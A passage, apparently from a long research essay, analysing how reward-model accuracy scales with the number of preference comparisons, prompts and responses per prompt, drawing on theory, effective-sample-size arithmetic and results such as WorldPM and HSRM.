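3. Be generous and suppose the policy knows the exact gold reward of every one of them. The best it can do is to take the highest, or an average response if all of them are below average. Let Z be the resulting gain. The task is now to limit the average of Z, which is roughly the largest of 2pM draws from a bell curve.
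4. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over all the candidates, where R is a candidate's reward, because the largest term is one of those in the sum. For a bell curve, each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tZ) is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).
5. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of tZ is no larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives: average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.
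6. This holds for every t, so one may choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ. The result is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The divergence part of the argument uses similar algebra, with K in place of log(1 + 2pM). A policy whose divergence is limited to K can gain about as much as picking the best of e^K random responses. Both limits apply, so the smaller one determines the maximum gain. With few comparisons, the limit from the data is the smaller one, and further optimisation is useless or harmful.

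All the diminishing returns come from step 3. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That average rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for the best of 1,000, and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because exceptional responses are so rare that finding a slightly better one takes many more draws.

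A policy can come close to this limit if the pairs are chosen well. One way is to compare each of √(2M) responses with all the others, so 300,000 comparisons can rank 774 responses from best to worst. A policy that chooses the highest-ranked possible answer then falls short of the limit by a factor of only about √2 when M is large and K isn't the constraint. Random errors in the verdicts don't change this in the long run, because they average out over the hundreds of comparisons that include each response.

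### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. But a reward model is useful because it can score responses and prompts that it wasn't trained on. All the test responses in the experiment were new to the proxies. Applied literally, the theorem would predict no gain, because none of the responses in the comparisons would be possible answers to a test prompt and p would be zero.

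Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises from one prompt to another, which is a reasonable reading. The way they paired the responses is a harder problem, because each response appears in only one comparison and a winner is therefore known only to have beaten one other response. The better of two draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56σ above the mean. Under the theorem's assumptions, disjoint pairs can never yield more than this, whether there are 600 of them or 300,000. Those assumptions therefore imply an almost flat curve for the experiment's data.

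The measured curve keeps rising instead of staying flat, presumably because the proxies learn what good responses have in common, a kind of generalisation the theorem leaves out. Generalisation could also produce a curve that rises and then levels off. If the gold score were a weighted sum of a few dozen features of a response, enough comparisons would determine the weights, and more data would then add nothing.

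The bell curve is also an idealisation, although a milder one. For four test prompts, the paper's appendix plots the gold scores of all 8,192 responses. All four distributions have a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

It seems best to treat the theorem as a source of a good guess for the formula. The evidence against a straight line comes from the measurements and would be just as strong without the theorem.

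### One update for two prompts

Some of the measured rise may come from longer training, as in the 2024 experiment. Each proxy goes through its data once, and each weight update uses 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest training set gives one update and the largest gives 500. With the experiment's optimiser and learning rate, one update moves each weight by about 0.00001, which leaves the proxy with the smallest training set practically untrained.

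More passes over the small sets might have improved their results, but probably not enough to produce a straight line. On a straight line, 128 prompts would bring only 13% of the total gain, but on the fitted curve they bring 70%. If the results at 128 and 1,000 prompts stayed the same, the result with 2 prompts would have to rise by two thirds of the total gain to be in line with them. A reward model trained on two prompts would then be almost as good as one trained on 128, which is hard to believe.

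There is also direct evidence on this point from an older experiment with the same kind of set-up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons with four passes over the same 2,000 and with one pass over 8,000. The last two involve the same amount of training. The figures are pairwise losses on unseen comparisons, averaged over proxies of different sizes:

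| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Repeating the old data produced 7% of the improvement that new data did, and the extra passes didn't change the gold score. These were older and mostly smaller models, and the control covers only one fourfold step, so it doesn't show what happens with one update or eight. But it makes training length an unlikely explanation for most of the curve.

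The ten points may also be less independent than they look. The 2026 paper calls the proxies "checkpoints" in one figure caption, which usually means snapshots of a single training run. With one pass, a constant learning rate and a fixed order of prompts, a snapshot after 16 prompts is the same as a separate proxy trained on those 16. If all ten points come from one run, the order of prompts would shift neighbouring points together, and the curve would look smoother than one from ten separate runs on different samples of prompts. The tiny p-values don't rule this out if, as seems likely, they reflect variation between test prompts rather than between training runs. This dependence probably matters little for judging whether the improvement is linear, but a good deal for choosing between log M and √log M.

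The result may not extend to human preferences, because the labels come from a model, and a neural network may be easier for another neural network to imitate than people are. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing human preferences next.

Every prompt has 300 comparisons, so M is always 300 times the number of prompts, and the data don't show whether the logarithm should be of comparisons or of prompts. If it should be of comparisons, 300 more on an old prompt would help as much as 300 on a new one, whereas if it should be of prompts, they might help very little. Ordinary preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt, so the answer would affect how the curve applies to them.

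### Gains per doubling since 2020

Studies that use human labels are older and cover narrower ranges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. A constant gain per doubling is logarithmic growth, but the data range covers only three doublings, and the rate was estimated from the results without testing whether a logarithmic curve fits better than a straight line. At that rate, gaining 1.1 points took 8,000 more comparisons at the start of the range and would take another 64,000 at the end. Labelling the whole dataset had already taken thousands of hours.

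*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) has an explicit logarithmic formula for reward models that judge how helpful a response is:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, close to the figure for summaries, while doubling the parameters adds only 0.5. The formula describes only one dataset. When the same team trained on the Reddit summaries, they found an abrupt change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula worked.

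Both of these experiments measured training data by the number of comparisons. *HSRM* (2026) instead increased the number of questions, with 64 solutions to each, which makes it the closest recent match to the questions arm of 2024. Its unusual reward model has only about 2 million parameters and takes as input the internal activations of the model that wrote the solution, Qwen3-1.7B, at the end of each reasoning step, rather than the solution's text. On GSM8K, the school maths set of Cobbe and colleagues, going from 25 training questions to 500 raised the best-of-8 score from 83.4% to 86.2%. On MATH, going from 10 to 125 raised it from 75.5% to 77.8%, along a noisier curve. These scores are averages over five seeds, more than most work in this area uses.

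The paper fits no curve to these results. A straight line through the two GSM8K figures would reach an impossible 127% at the full training set of 7,500 questions, while a logarithmic curve would reach about 89%.

Reward models that judge responses by written criteria level off almost immediately. *CDRRM* (2026) uses one model to write a list of criteria for judging a pair of responses and another to apply them. The first scored 85.6 on average after 1,000 training samples and 86.0 after 12,000. The second improved up to 3,000 samples and then stayed level up to 20,000. The paper attributes this to the explicit criteria, which it says make the task easy to learn from little data.

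| | Range | Measure | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons | pairwise accuracy | 1.1 |
| *HSRM*, GSM8K | 25 to 500 questions | best-of-8 | 0.6 |
| *HSRM*, MATH | 10 to 125 questions | best-of-8 | 0.6 |
| *CDRRM*, criteria writer | 1,000 to 12,000 samples | benchmark average | 0.1 |

In every row but the first, the last column is the difference between the results for the smallest and largest sets, divided by the number of doublings. The measures are too different to rank the rows, but in all of them the gains are small for the amount of data. At a much larger scale, *WorldPM* (2025) reports that the loss of preference models trained on up to 15 million pairs follows power laws, which also means diminishing returns.

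### A slow start

Some curves are nearly flat at first. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data for proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers found simple formulas for the effect of model size but none as simple for the effect of data.

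The 2026 curve has no such flat stretch. Its points from 600 comparisons upwards fit √log M well, even though 1,800 comparisons in that study cover only six prompts. Newer base models may already encode more about what makes a response good, so that a few examples are enough to bring it out. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the largest proxies of 2022 were bigger than two of the three in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspected that some of their result might be peculiar to their set-up, since other experiments at OpenAI had shown larger models getting past the threshold sooner.

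Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same pattern in maths. They trained verifiers (their word for reward models) on increasing numbers of GSM8K questions, with 100 solutions to each. With few questions, using the verifier to pick a solution was no better than taking a single answer from a model fine-tuned on the same questions. With enough questions it was much better, and a verifier with 175 billion parameters needed fewer questions to beat the single answer than one with 6 billion. They also trained the model that wrote the solutions on the growing set, so the curves reflect improvements in both the verifier and the solutions it chose from.

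A curve that starts slowly and ends with diminishing returns is S-shaped, and the middle of an S looks straight. An experiment that covered only the middle could therefore correctly find nearly linear growth on an evenly spaced axis. This is unlikely for the 2024 experiment if we count labels, since its smallest set already had 55,000 labelled solutions, but it is less clear if we count questions, because those solutions belonged to only about 1,400 of them. Cobbe and colleagues thought the slow start in their own experiment came from having too few questions, because a verifier trained on a small set memorises the right answer to each question before it learns what correct reasoning looks like.

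## Why might a new prompt be worth more than another solution to an old one?

Suppose a training set has 40 solutions to the question "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 50?" Every correct one ends in 1,275. A reward model can get all 40 labels right by learning that number, which won't help it with any other question. Adding a question with a different answer exposes this shortcut, while adding another solution to the same question does not. Cobbe and colleagues blamed this kind of memorising for the slow start of their verifiers.

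Solutions to one question also resemble each other in less obvious ways. The same policy wrote them, so many will use the same method and go wrong at the same step. Each new solution therefore partly repeats the earlier ones. Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and survey sampling has a formula for how much this repetition reduces the effective sample size.

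### How many independent examples?

We can treat each labelled solution as a noisy measurement of something the reward model has to learn. Some of the noise comes from the prompt, so all K solutions to that prompt share it. The rest differs from solution to solution. Let r be the shared noise as a fraction of the total variance, which is also the correlation between the measurements from two solutions to the same prompt.

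Averaging over the whole training set divides the variance of the shared part by m, the number of prompts, and the variance of the rest by mK, the number of solutions. In units of the variance of a single measurement, the average therefore has variance

r/m + (1 − r)/(mK)

An average of n fully independent measurements would have variance 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of examples:

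n = mK / (1 + (K − 1)r)

Every solution counts in full when r is 0, while extra solutions add nothing when r is 1, because n then equals m. For values in between, a prompt is never worth more than 1/r examples, however many solutions it has. With r = 0.2, that limit is 5, and a prompt with 5 solutions is worth 2.8 examples while one with 40 is worth 4.5.

Here is the effective number for three of the training sets from the 2024 experiment:

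| Training set | Labelled solutions | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 questions × 40 | 55,000 | 18,600 | 6,250 | 2,700 |
| 11,000 questions × 5 | 55,000 | 45,800 | 30,600 | 18,300 |
| 11,000 questions × 40 | 440,000 | 149,200 | 50,000 | 21,500 |

For every r above zero, the set with more questions has more effective examples for the same number of labels. With r = 0.2, it has nearly five times as many.

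The value 0.2 is only an illustration. If the policy's success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the right-or-wrong labels of two solutions to the same question would have a correlation of one third. But a reward model learns from the text of a solution as well as its label, and the overlap in what the model learns from two solutions is much harder to measure.

### The count grows in a straight line, but accuracy needn't

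With 40 solutions per question, eight times as many questions give eight times as many effective examples, whatever r is. This doesn't by itself explain a "nearly linear" improvement, because the formula only counts effective examples and doesn't measure how much each one improves accuracy.

Even pollsters get diminishing returns from larger samples. The typical error of an average is proportional to 1/√n, so going from 6,250 effective examples to 50,000 cuts the error by about 65%. The first of the three doublings brings 45% of that reduction, the second 32% and the third 23%. If the error fell in a straight line as examples were added, those shares would be 14%, 29% and 57%.

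Suppose instead that a reward model gains the same accuracy from each doubling of n, and that the questions arm of the 2024 experiment gains 5 points. With r = 0.2, the solutions arm goes from 30,600 effective examples to 50,000 and gains 1.2 points. Adding questions improves accuracy more than adding solutions at every equal budget, as Hou and colleagues found, even though accuracy in this example grows logarithmically with n.

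We can't estimate r from the September 2026 experiment because every prompt had 300 comparisons, but repeating it with fewer comparisons per prompt could make that possible. If r is 0.2, 300 comparisons on a prompt are equivalent to 4.9 independent ones, and 30 are equivalent to 4.4. Training on the same 1,000 prompts with 30 comparisons each should then lose only about 1% of the total gain, assuming that the gain follows √log of the effective number. In the theorem of Aouad and colleagues, all comparisons count equally, whichever prompt they belong to, and on their fitted curve the same cut would lose a third of the gain. These predictions differ enough that a few training runs should show which is closer.

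### Overfitting in a single pass

When building InstructGPT at OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first shuffled the comparisons from all the prompts into one dataset and trained the reward model on it, treating each comparison as a separate example. The model overfitted within a single pass over the data because comparisons from the same prompt were related.

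Their explanation is that a single pass over the data still trained the model on the same response several times. When a prompt has nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. Shuffling scatters those eight across the dataset, so the same text can contribute to up to eight separate weight updates.

Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single item in a batch. The loss averages over the comparisons within the prompt, so a prompt with 36 comparisons counts as much as one with 6. The reward model no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on unseen comparisons was much better. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each response only once.

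This is good evidence that 36 comparisons on one prompt are worth far less than 36 comparisons on different prompts. It is weaker evidence about maths, where 40 solutions to a question are sampled separately and each has its own label. The solutions may share a method and an answer, but the reward model doesn't train on the same solution eight times.

Lightman and colleagues had a similar worry in maths once they began to label several solutions to the same problem, so they added test problems to their training set. They did not establish how many distinct problems a reward model needs or how quickly it overfits to the ones it is trained on.

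### Two hundred solutions to the same problem

A formula for averages can only be a rough guide to neural networks. A reward model learns many things at once, and each may have its own r. Two solutions to one geometry question share almost everything they can teach about that particular figure, so r is near 1 there. But an arithmetic slip in one solution may have little to do with a sign error in another, and for learning to spot slips r could be close to 0. (The formula also treats prompts as independent of each other. If new prompts resemble old ones, the effective number grows more slowly than m.)

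The small-scale curves of Lightman and colleagues suggest that r can be very low. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model, then trained a series of reward models on each of three kinds of label for the same solutions: step-by-step labels from a larger process reward model, that larger model's judgment of each solution as a whole, and a simple check of the final answer. A further series used step labels on solutions chosen by active learning.

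The reward models with step labels did best at every number of solutions per problem. The straight lines fitted to their results on a logarithmic axis imply that going from 100 solutions per problem to 200 helped roughly as much as going from 1 to 2.

That is far from what r = 0.2 would give. If accuracy grew with the logarithm of the effective number, doubling from 100 to 200 solutions would add only 4% as much accuracy as the first doubling. The two gains would be about equal only if r were well below 0.01.

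Step labels may be the reason. They locate the first mistake in each wrong solution, and two wrong solutions to the same problem can go wrong in different places. An outcome label marks both as wrong without identifying the mistake. Lightman and colleagues don't report a fitted line for outcome reward models, the kind that Hou and colleagues trained, so extra solutions may lose their value sooner for those models. Even so, further solutions to a prompt may still be useful after the first five.

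### Questions that the policy almost always gets wrong

On hard questions, a few samples often include no right solution. Pairwise training can't use such a question, because it needs a right solution to compare with the wrong ones. Cross-entropy can use it, but from five wrong solutions the model most easily learns that the question is hard. A score that depends only on the question doesn't help to choose between its solutions. Lightman and colleagues similarly argue that one more "wrong" label on a hard problem adds little, since most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere and the label doesn't show where.

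If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that K samples include both a right and a wrong solution is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Policy's success rate on the question | 5 samples | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (or 98%) | 10% | 55% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 41% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Very easy questions are like very hard ones, except that the rare sample is a mistake instead of a correct answer. On questions of medium difficulty, five samples are nearly always enough.

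This doesn't justify taking 40 solutions to each hard question if questions are free and only labels cost money. In that case, it is still better to spread the labels over more questions. Suppose the policy solves each question 2% of the time and we can label 55,000 solutions. Taking 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions yields about 1,060 questions with both correct and incorrect solutions, while taking 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions yields about 760.

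Whether a new question is worth more than another solution depends on what the question costs. If it costs more than about 2.3 labelled solutions, taking 40 samples per question yields more of these mixed questions for the same money than taking 5. For questions that the policy solves half the time, taking 40 is better only if a new question costs more than 520 labelled solutions. A sensible developer would therefore sample more solutions for the questions that need them.

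### Conflicting results from fine-tuning

Two studies directly compare adding new prompts with adding more responses to old ones, but both train the language model that writes the responses, not a reward model. Both mainly use supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses. The two studies found opposite results.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found that more responses are better. They started from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness that has two responses per prompt. Two other language models, Curie and Alpaca, supplied a third and a fourth, and a public reward model ranked all four. The researchers then divided the same number of ranked responses in three ways and trained two models on each, with either supervised fine-tuning or a method called PRO, which learns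 from the whole ranking as well as imitating the top response. A second reward model scored the results:

| Model and method | 24,000 prompts × 2 | 16,000 × 3 | 12,000 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, fine-tuning | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Using half as many prompts with twice as many responses per prompt gave better results in every row, and did so again when the researchers repeated the comparison with an eighth of the data. New prompts sometimes helped surprisingly little. With two responses per prompt, going from 3,000 prompts to 24,000 raised the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's score by 0.8 points, while keeping the 3,000 prompts and going from two responses to four raised it by 2.3.

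Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found the reverse in maths and programming. The team, at Nvidia, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on seven datasets, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, all with responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The first four datasets have one response per prompt. The later ones have more prompts and more responses, up to 383,000 prompts with an average of nearly six responses each. Liu and colleagues then fitted the formula

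accuracy = a · log₂(prompts) + b · log₂(responses per prompt) + c

to the seven results, where accuracy is the average over two maths competitions and two sets of programming problems. They got a = 4.831 for prompts and b = 2.635 for responses, with an R² of 0.989.

Before fitting, Liu and colleagues rescaled both logarithms to have a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient of 4.831 is the gain in points per standard deviation, not per doubling. The number of prompts varied over about 3.4 doublings and the number of responses over about 2.5. If the standard deviations are in about the same proportion, doubling the prompts was worth roughly 1.4 times as much as doubling the responses, rather than the 1.8 times that the raw coefficients suggest.

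Seven points are also very few for fitting a formula with three constants, especially because prompts and responses increased together in some of the steps. In the final step, the team kept the number of prompts about the same and nearly doubled the responses, and accuracy on one of the maths competitions rose from 41.3% to 49.3%, a large gain for the supposedly weaker factor. The regression fits well with logarithmic growth in both counts, but Liu and colleagues chose the logarithms in advance and didn't compare them with a straight line.

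### What might reconcile them

The biggest difference is probably how the experiments use extra responses. Song and colleagues use only the top-ranked response to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, so going from two responses to four means training on the best of four instead of the better of two. If quality followed a bell curve, the chosen response would improve on average from 0.56 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The model sees fewer prompts but imitates better answers. Liu and colleagues didn't rank responses this way, so their extra responses added variety without improving quality.

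A reward model doesn't imitate its training responses, so it gets no benefit from this. Song and colleagues' result is therefore a weak argument against collecting more prompts for reward models.

Better examples can't be the whole explanation, though. If they were, PRO should have gained no more than plain fine-tuning, but it gained more in three of the four matched comparisons. One reason may be that the same number of responses can produce different numbers of comparisons. Two responses to a prompt make one pair and four make six, so 12,000 prompts with four responses contain 72,000 pairs, three times as many as 24,000 prompts with two. Those pairs overlap, but a reward model could still learn from them.

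The tasks differ too. Song and colleagues suggest that a model already has most of what it needs to be helpful and harmless, and that a few prompts are enough to bring it out. But competition problems take a wide range of techniques, and a new problem is more likely to require one the model hasn't seen.

Search engines offer a closer parallel, because a text retriever scores how well a passage answers a query, much as a reward model scores a response to a prompt. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared four ways of dividing a fixed number of relevant-passage labels, from one label on every query to four labels on a quarter of the queries. The quality of the top results fell steadily as the labels were concentrated on fewer queries. The paper recommends covering more queries when people do the labelling, and adding both queries and labels per query when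 a language model does it cheaply. Retrieval is only an analogy, but this result agrees with the 2024 result for reward models, at a much smaller number of labels per query.

### What a prompt costs

Few studies seem to directly compare new prompts with more solutions to old ones for training reward models, and recent work on labelling budgets is mostly about other questions. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) and *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) both examine how to divide a budget between supervised fine-tuning and the preference or reinforcement learning stage that follows. The 2026 paper assumes that the prompts are already available and treats labelling as the main expense, ahead of computing, even when a label costs only about a tenth of a cent.

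For ordinary chat, that is a reasonable picture. Users write prompts all day, and the expensive part is judging the responses. *Balancing the Budget* puts a preference label from GPT-4o at $0.0011 and cites $0.67 for one from a person, about 600 times as much. At the human price, $6,700 buys 10,000 comparisons. If the prompts are free and r is 0.2, spreading them over 10,000 prompts gives 10,000 effective examples, while putting ten on each of 1,000 prompts gives about 3,600. (People do save some time by reading a prompt once and ranking several responses, which is why Ouyang and colleagues used rankings.)

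In maths the costs are the other way round, because labels are almost free but new questions aren't. Suppose a new question costs c times as much as sampling and checking one solution. A question with K solutions then costs c + K units, and the K that gives the most effective examples for the money is

K = √( c(1 − r)/r )

With r = 0.2, the best number of solutions per question is about 6 when a question costs as much as 10 solutions, and 40 when it costs as much as 400. At made-up prices of $4 per question and one cent per solution, the 2024 experiment's 40 solutions per question would be the best number.

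Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, arrive at the same square root for a related problem. They ask how many prompts and how many responses per prompt one needs to estimate how well a policy is doing. Their basic bound on the sampling error is proportional to

1/√m + 1/√(mK)

If the total number of responses mK is fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when K is 1. So one response per prompt is best when new prompts take no extra compute. When they do, the bound gives K = c^(2/3), where c is the compute needed to read a new prompt relative to writing one response. For c = 10, K is about 4.6. A refined version that separates the variation between prompts from the variation within them gives the square-root formula above, with this c. But the analysis gives no explicit rule for dividing preference labels,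 so it supports the general reasoning more than any particular number for reward models.

Hou and colleagues advise collecting diverse prompts first. With r = 0.2, five solutions per question give more effective examples for the money than 40 as long as a new question costs less than 50 labelled solutions. In the earlier cost example, a question cost as much as ten solutions. At that price, 11,000 questions with five solutions each cost the same as 1,375 questions with 110 solutions each, but they give 30,600 effective examples instead of 6,600. The advice therefore holds easily at that price, but not if a question costs hundreds of times as much as a solution.

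Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from seven collections, removed duplicates and many of the easier ones, and found that new and different prompts become hard to find beyond a certain number. At that point, they recommend more responses per prompt as the practical alternative.

A developer who has used all 11,000 MATH questions is in the same position. With r = 0.2, doubling the solutions per question from 40 to 80 would raise the effective number of labelled solutions by only 5%, from 50,000 to about 52,400. It would make more sense to use the extra samples on questions that still have no correct solution. If the policy solves such a question 2% of the time, another 40 attempts have a 55% chance of producing one.

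## Does the pattern hold for other tasks and larger reward models?

The "nearly linear" claim is based on maths questions and probably on reward models with 9 billion parameters. On another task, more data might not help, or each addition might help less than the last.

Most experiments outside maths test whether more data helps, but not whether the gains follow a straight line. Few vary the number of prompts while keeping the number of responses per prompt fixed, as Hou and colleagues did. Most measure the amount of training by total comparisons, tokens (words or pieces of words) or training steps, or they keep the data the same and enlarge the model.

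### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest of these experiments is *WorldPM*, by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Its labels come from readers' votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with posts as the prompts and replies as the responses. The researchers scored each reply by its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one point if the person who asked had accepted it. They then drew about 15 million random pairs of replies with different scores and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass.

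The horizontal axis of their plots shows the total number of pairs. The researchers don't state how many pairs come from each post, but it can't be many. Most posts have only one reply, so they can't form a pair, and the others typically have fewer than six. Five replies make at most ten pairs, so the 15 million pairs probably cover more than a million posts. If the researchers drew one pair from each post, as their description seems to say, the number of pairs equals the number of prompts. The plots therefore come closer to showing the effect of more prompts than the axis label suggests.

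The twelve test sets fall into three groups. In the adversarial tests, the worse response looks good but contains a planted error, misses the point or is incomplete. The objective tests have right answers, in maths, programming, specialist knowledge and following instructions. In the subjective tests, people or GPT-4 simply chose the response they preferred. The measure is the pairwise loss on these tests, where lower is better and guessing gets 0.69. As the training data grew, the loss changed as follows:

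| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | fell | fell | fell |
| Objective (6 sets) | no improvement on any set | fell slightly on two sets, rose on some harder ones | fell on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | levelled off or rose | levelled off or rose | levelled off or rose |

In the objective row, more forum data raised the 7B reward model's loss on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but lowered the 72B model's loss. It is therefore risky to generalise from one size of reward model.

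*WorldPM* describes the curve as a power law where the loss falls. The main text gives no exponents and doesn't compare the power law with a straight line or any other curve, so this is weaker evidence about shape than the direct test of September 2026. But the researchers clearly don't expect a straight line. They write that, under scaling laws, linear improvements in performance take exponential growth in data, which means performance grows logarithmically with data. They also took snapshots of the 72B model after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, fine-tuned them on other preference data, and found that large gains had already appeared by 5 million.

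The exact shape of the curve may not be reliable. For each model size, the points appear to be snapshots of one training run. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was still rising during the first tenth of that run. Only the stretch from about 1.5 million to 15 million pairs therefore shows the effect of more data at a constant learning rate. That is 3.3 doublings, hardly more than in the 2024 experiment. The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly at around 12.6 million pairs, which no smooth formula predicts. The researchers think the model had learned a more general way of representing preferences, but a single run can't show whether the drop would happen again.

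### Whose taste?

A reward model learned nothing about human preferences from 15 million human votes, which seems odd. *WorldPM* attributes this mostly to style.

On StackExchange, longer replies tend to get slightly more votes. A reward model picks up this pattern early and relies on it more than voters do. Very early in training, the model's accuracy was 82% on forum pairs where voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. So the model gradually stopped using length as a shortcut. If the people or models judging a subjective test like long answers with plenty of headings, a reward model will score lower for no longer relying on length, even if it has become better at judging content.

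The researchers tested this explanation by adding style information back to the reward model's scores. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts each verdict in the test set from the difference between the model's two scores and from differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. This correction considerably changed the results on verdicts from GPT-4 and from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on pairs of answers. The effect was greater for larger models and later in training, as it should be if the explanation is right. With the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 verdicts, where it was still slightly behind.

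But the corrected curves still didn't improve with more data, which the researchers acknowledge as an open question. The third subjective test is a bigger problem for their explanation. It uses HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed written guidelines. Correcting for style made almost no difference on that test, yet the loss didn't fall there either, so style can be only part of the explanation.

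Some of the curves may rise because performance is measured by loss. Suppose judges prefer the better of two responses only 70% of the time. A reward model that gives that response a 70% chance of winning has an average loss of 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for guessing. If further training raises its confidence to 90%, its average loss becomes 0.76, which is worse than guessing, even though it still ranks the pair the same way. Overconfidence can't explain the flat curves in the style analysis, though, because the regression there also rescales the scores, which removes most of it.

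The most convincing explanation may be that the training labels and the tests reflect the tastes of different people. Accuracy on unseen StackExchange votes kept improving with more data and larger models, even though those votes are also subjective. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues also improved with more data when the training and test judgements came from the same project. More data seems to teach a reward model the tastes of the people who supplied the labels, which doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting other people's.

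A further experiment in *WorldPM* shows how much the choice of judge matters. The reward models chose the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and a language model then judged the chosen responses on two benchmarks, Alpaca Eval and Arena Hard. The Arena Hard judge is told to value concise answers, whereas the Alpaca Eval judge is asked only which output is best from a human perspective. The 72B reward model did best on Alpaca Eval after training on 0.6 million pairs, or 4% of the data, but kept improving on Arena Hard until 10 million.

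The forum data did help with other people's preferences once the reward model had some examples of them. The researchers took 72B models with and without the forum training and fine-tuned both on three other preference datasets. These are their accuracies on Chatbot Arena votes and on picking the correct solution to MATH problems, corrected for style:

| Fine-tuning data | Arena votes, without forum training | Arena votes, with | MATH, without | MATH, with |
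|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The forum votes add between 0.8 and 1.9 points on the subjective test and between 3.7 and 7.2 on maths. Both gains are smallest when the fine-tuning dataset is largest. This is what one would expect if returns diminish, but the three datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The results also show that more data can help on a subjective task, though 15 million pairs is a lot of data for a gain of less than two points.

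### A larger reward model that did worse

Hou and colleagues found a similar divide between reasoning and taste. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. With four responses per prompt, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored 53.5% on MATH, against 51.4% with the smaller one, and 32.6% against 30.1% on GPQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored slightly lower, at 70.4% against 71.0%. On AlignBench, which tests the general quality of a model's answers in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better.

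They suggest this may be because a larger reward model fits the noise in people's preference labels instead of learning the preferences better. This is plausible, since a larger model can memorise more, but they did not test it. One test would be to train both sizes on cleaner labels and see whether the gap closes.

Other explanations fit just as well. AlignBench scored the policies, not the reward models, so the problem could have arisen during reinforcement learning. The preferences in the training data may also differ from AlignBench's scoring criteria, in which case a reward model that learned those preferences more exactly would do worse by those criteria. This would be the same mismatch seen with StackExchange votes, and it can arise without noise. Larger reward models also aren't always worse at matters of taste. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, they predicted people's judgements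 of summaries better than smaller ones did.

### Comparisons that need no judge

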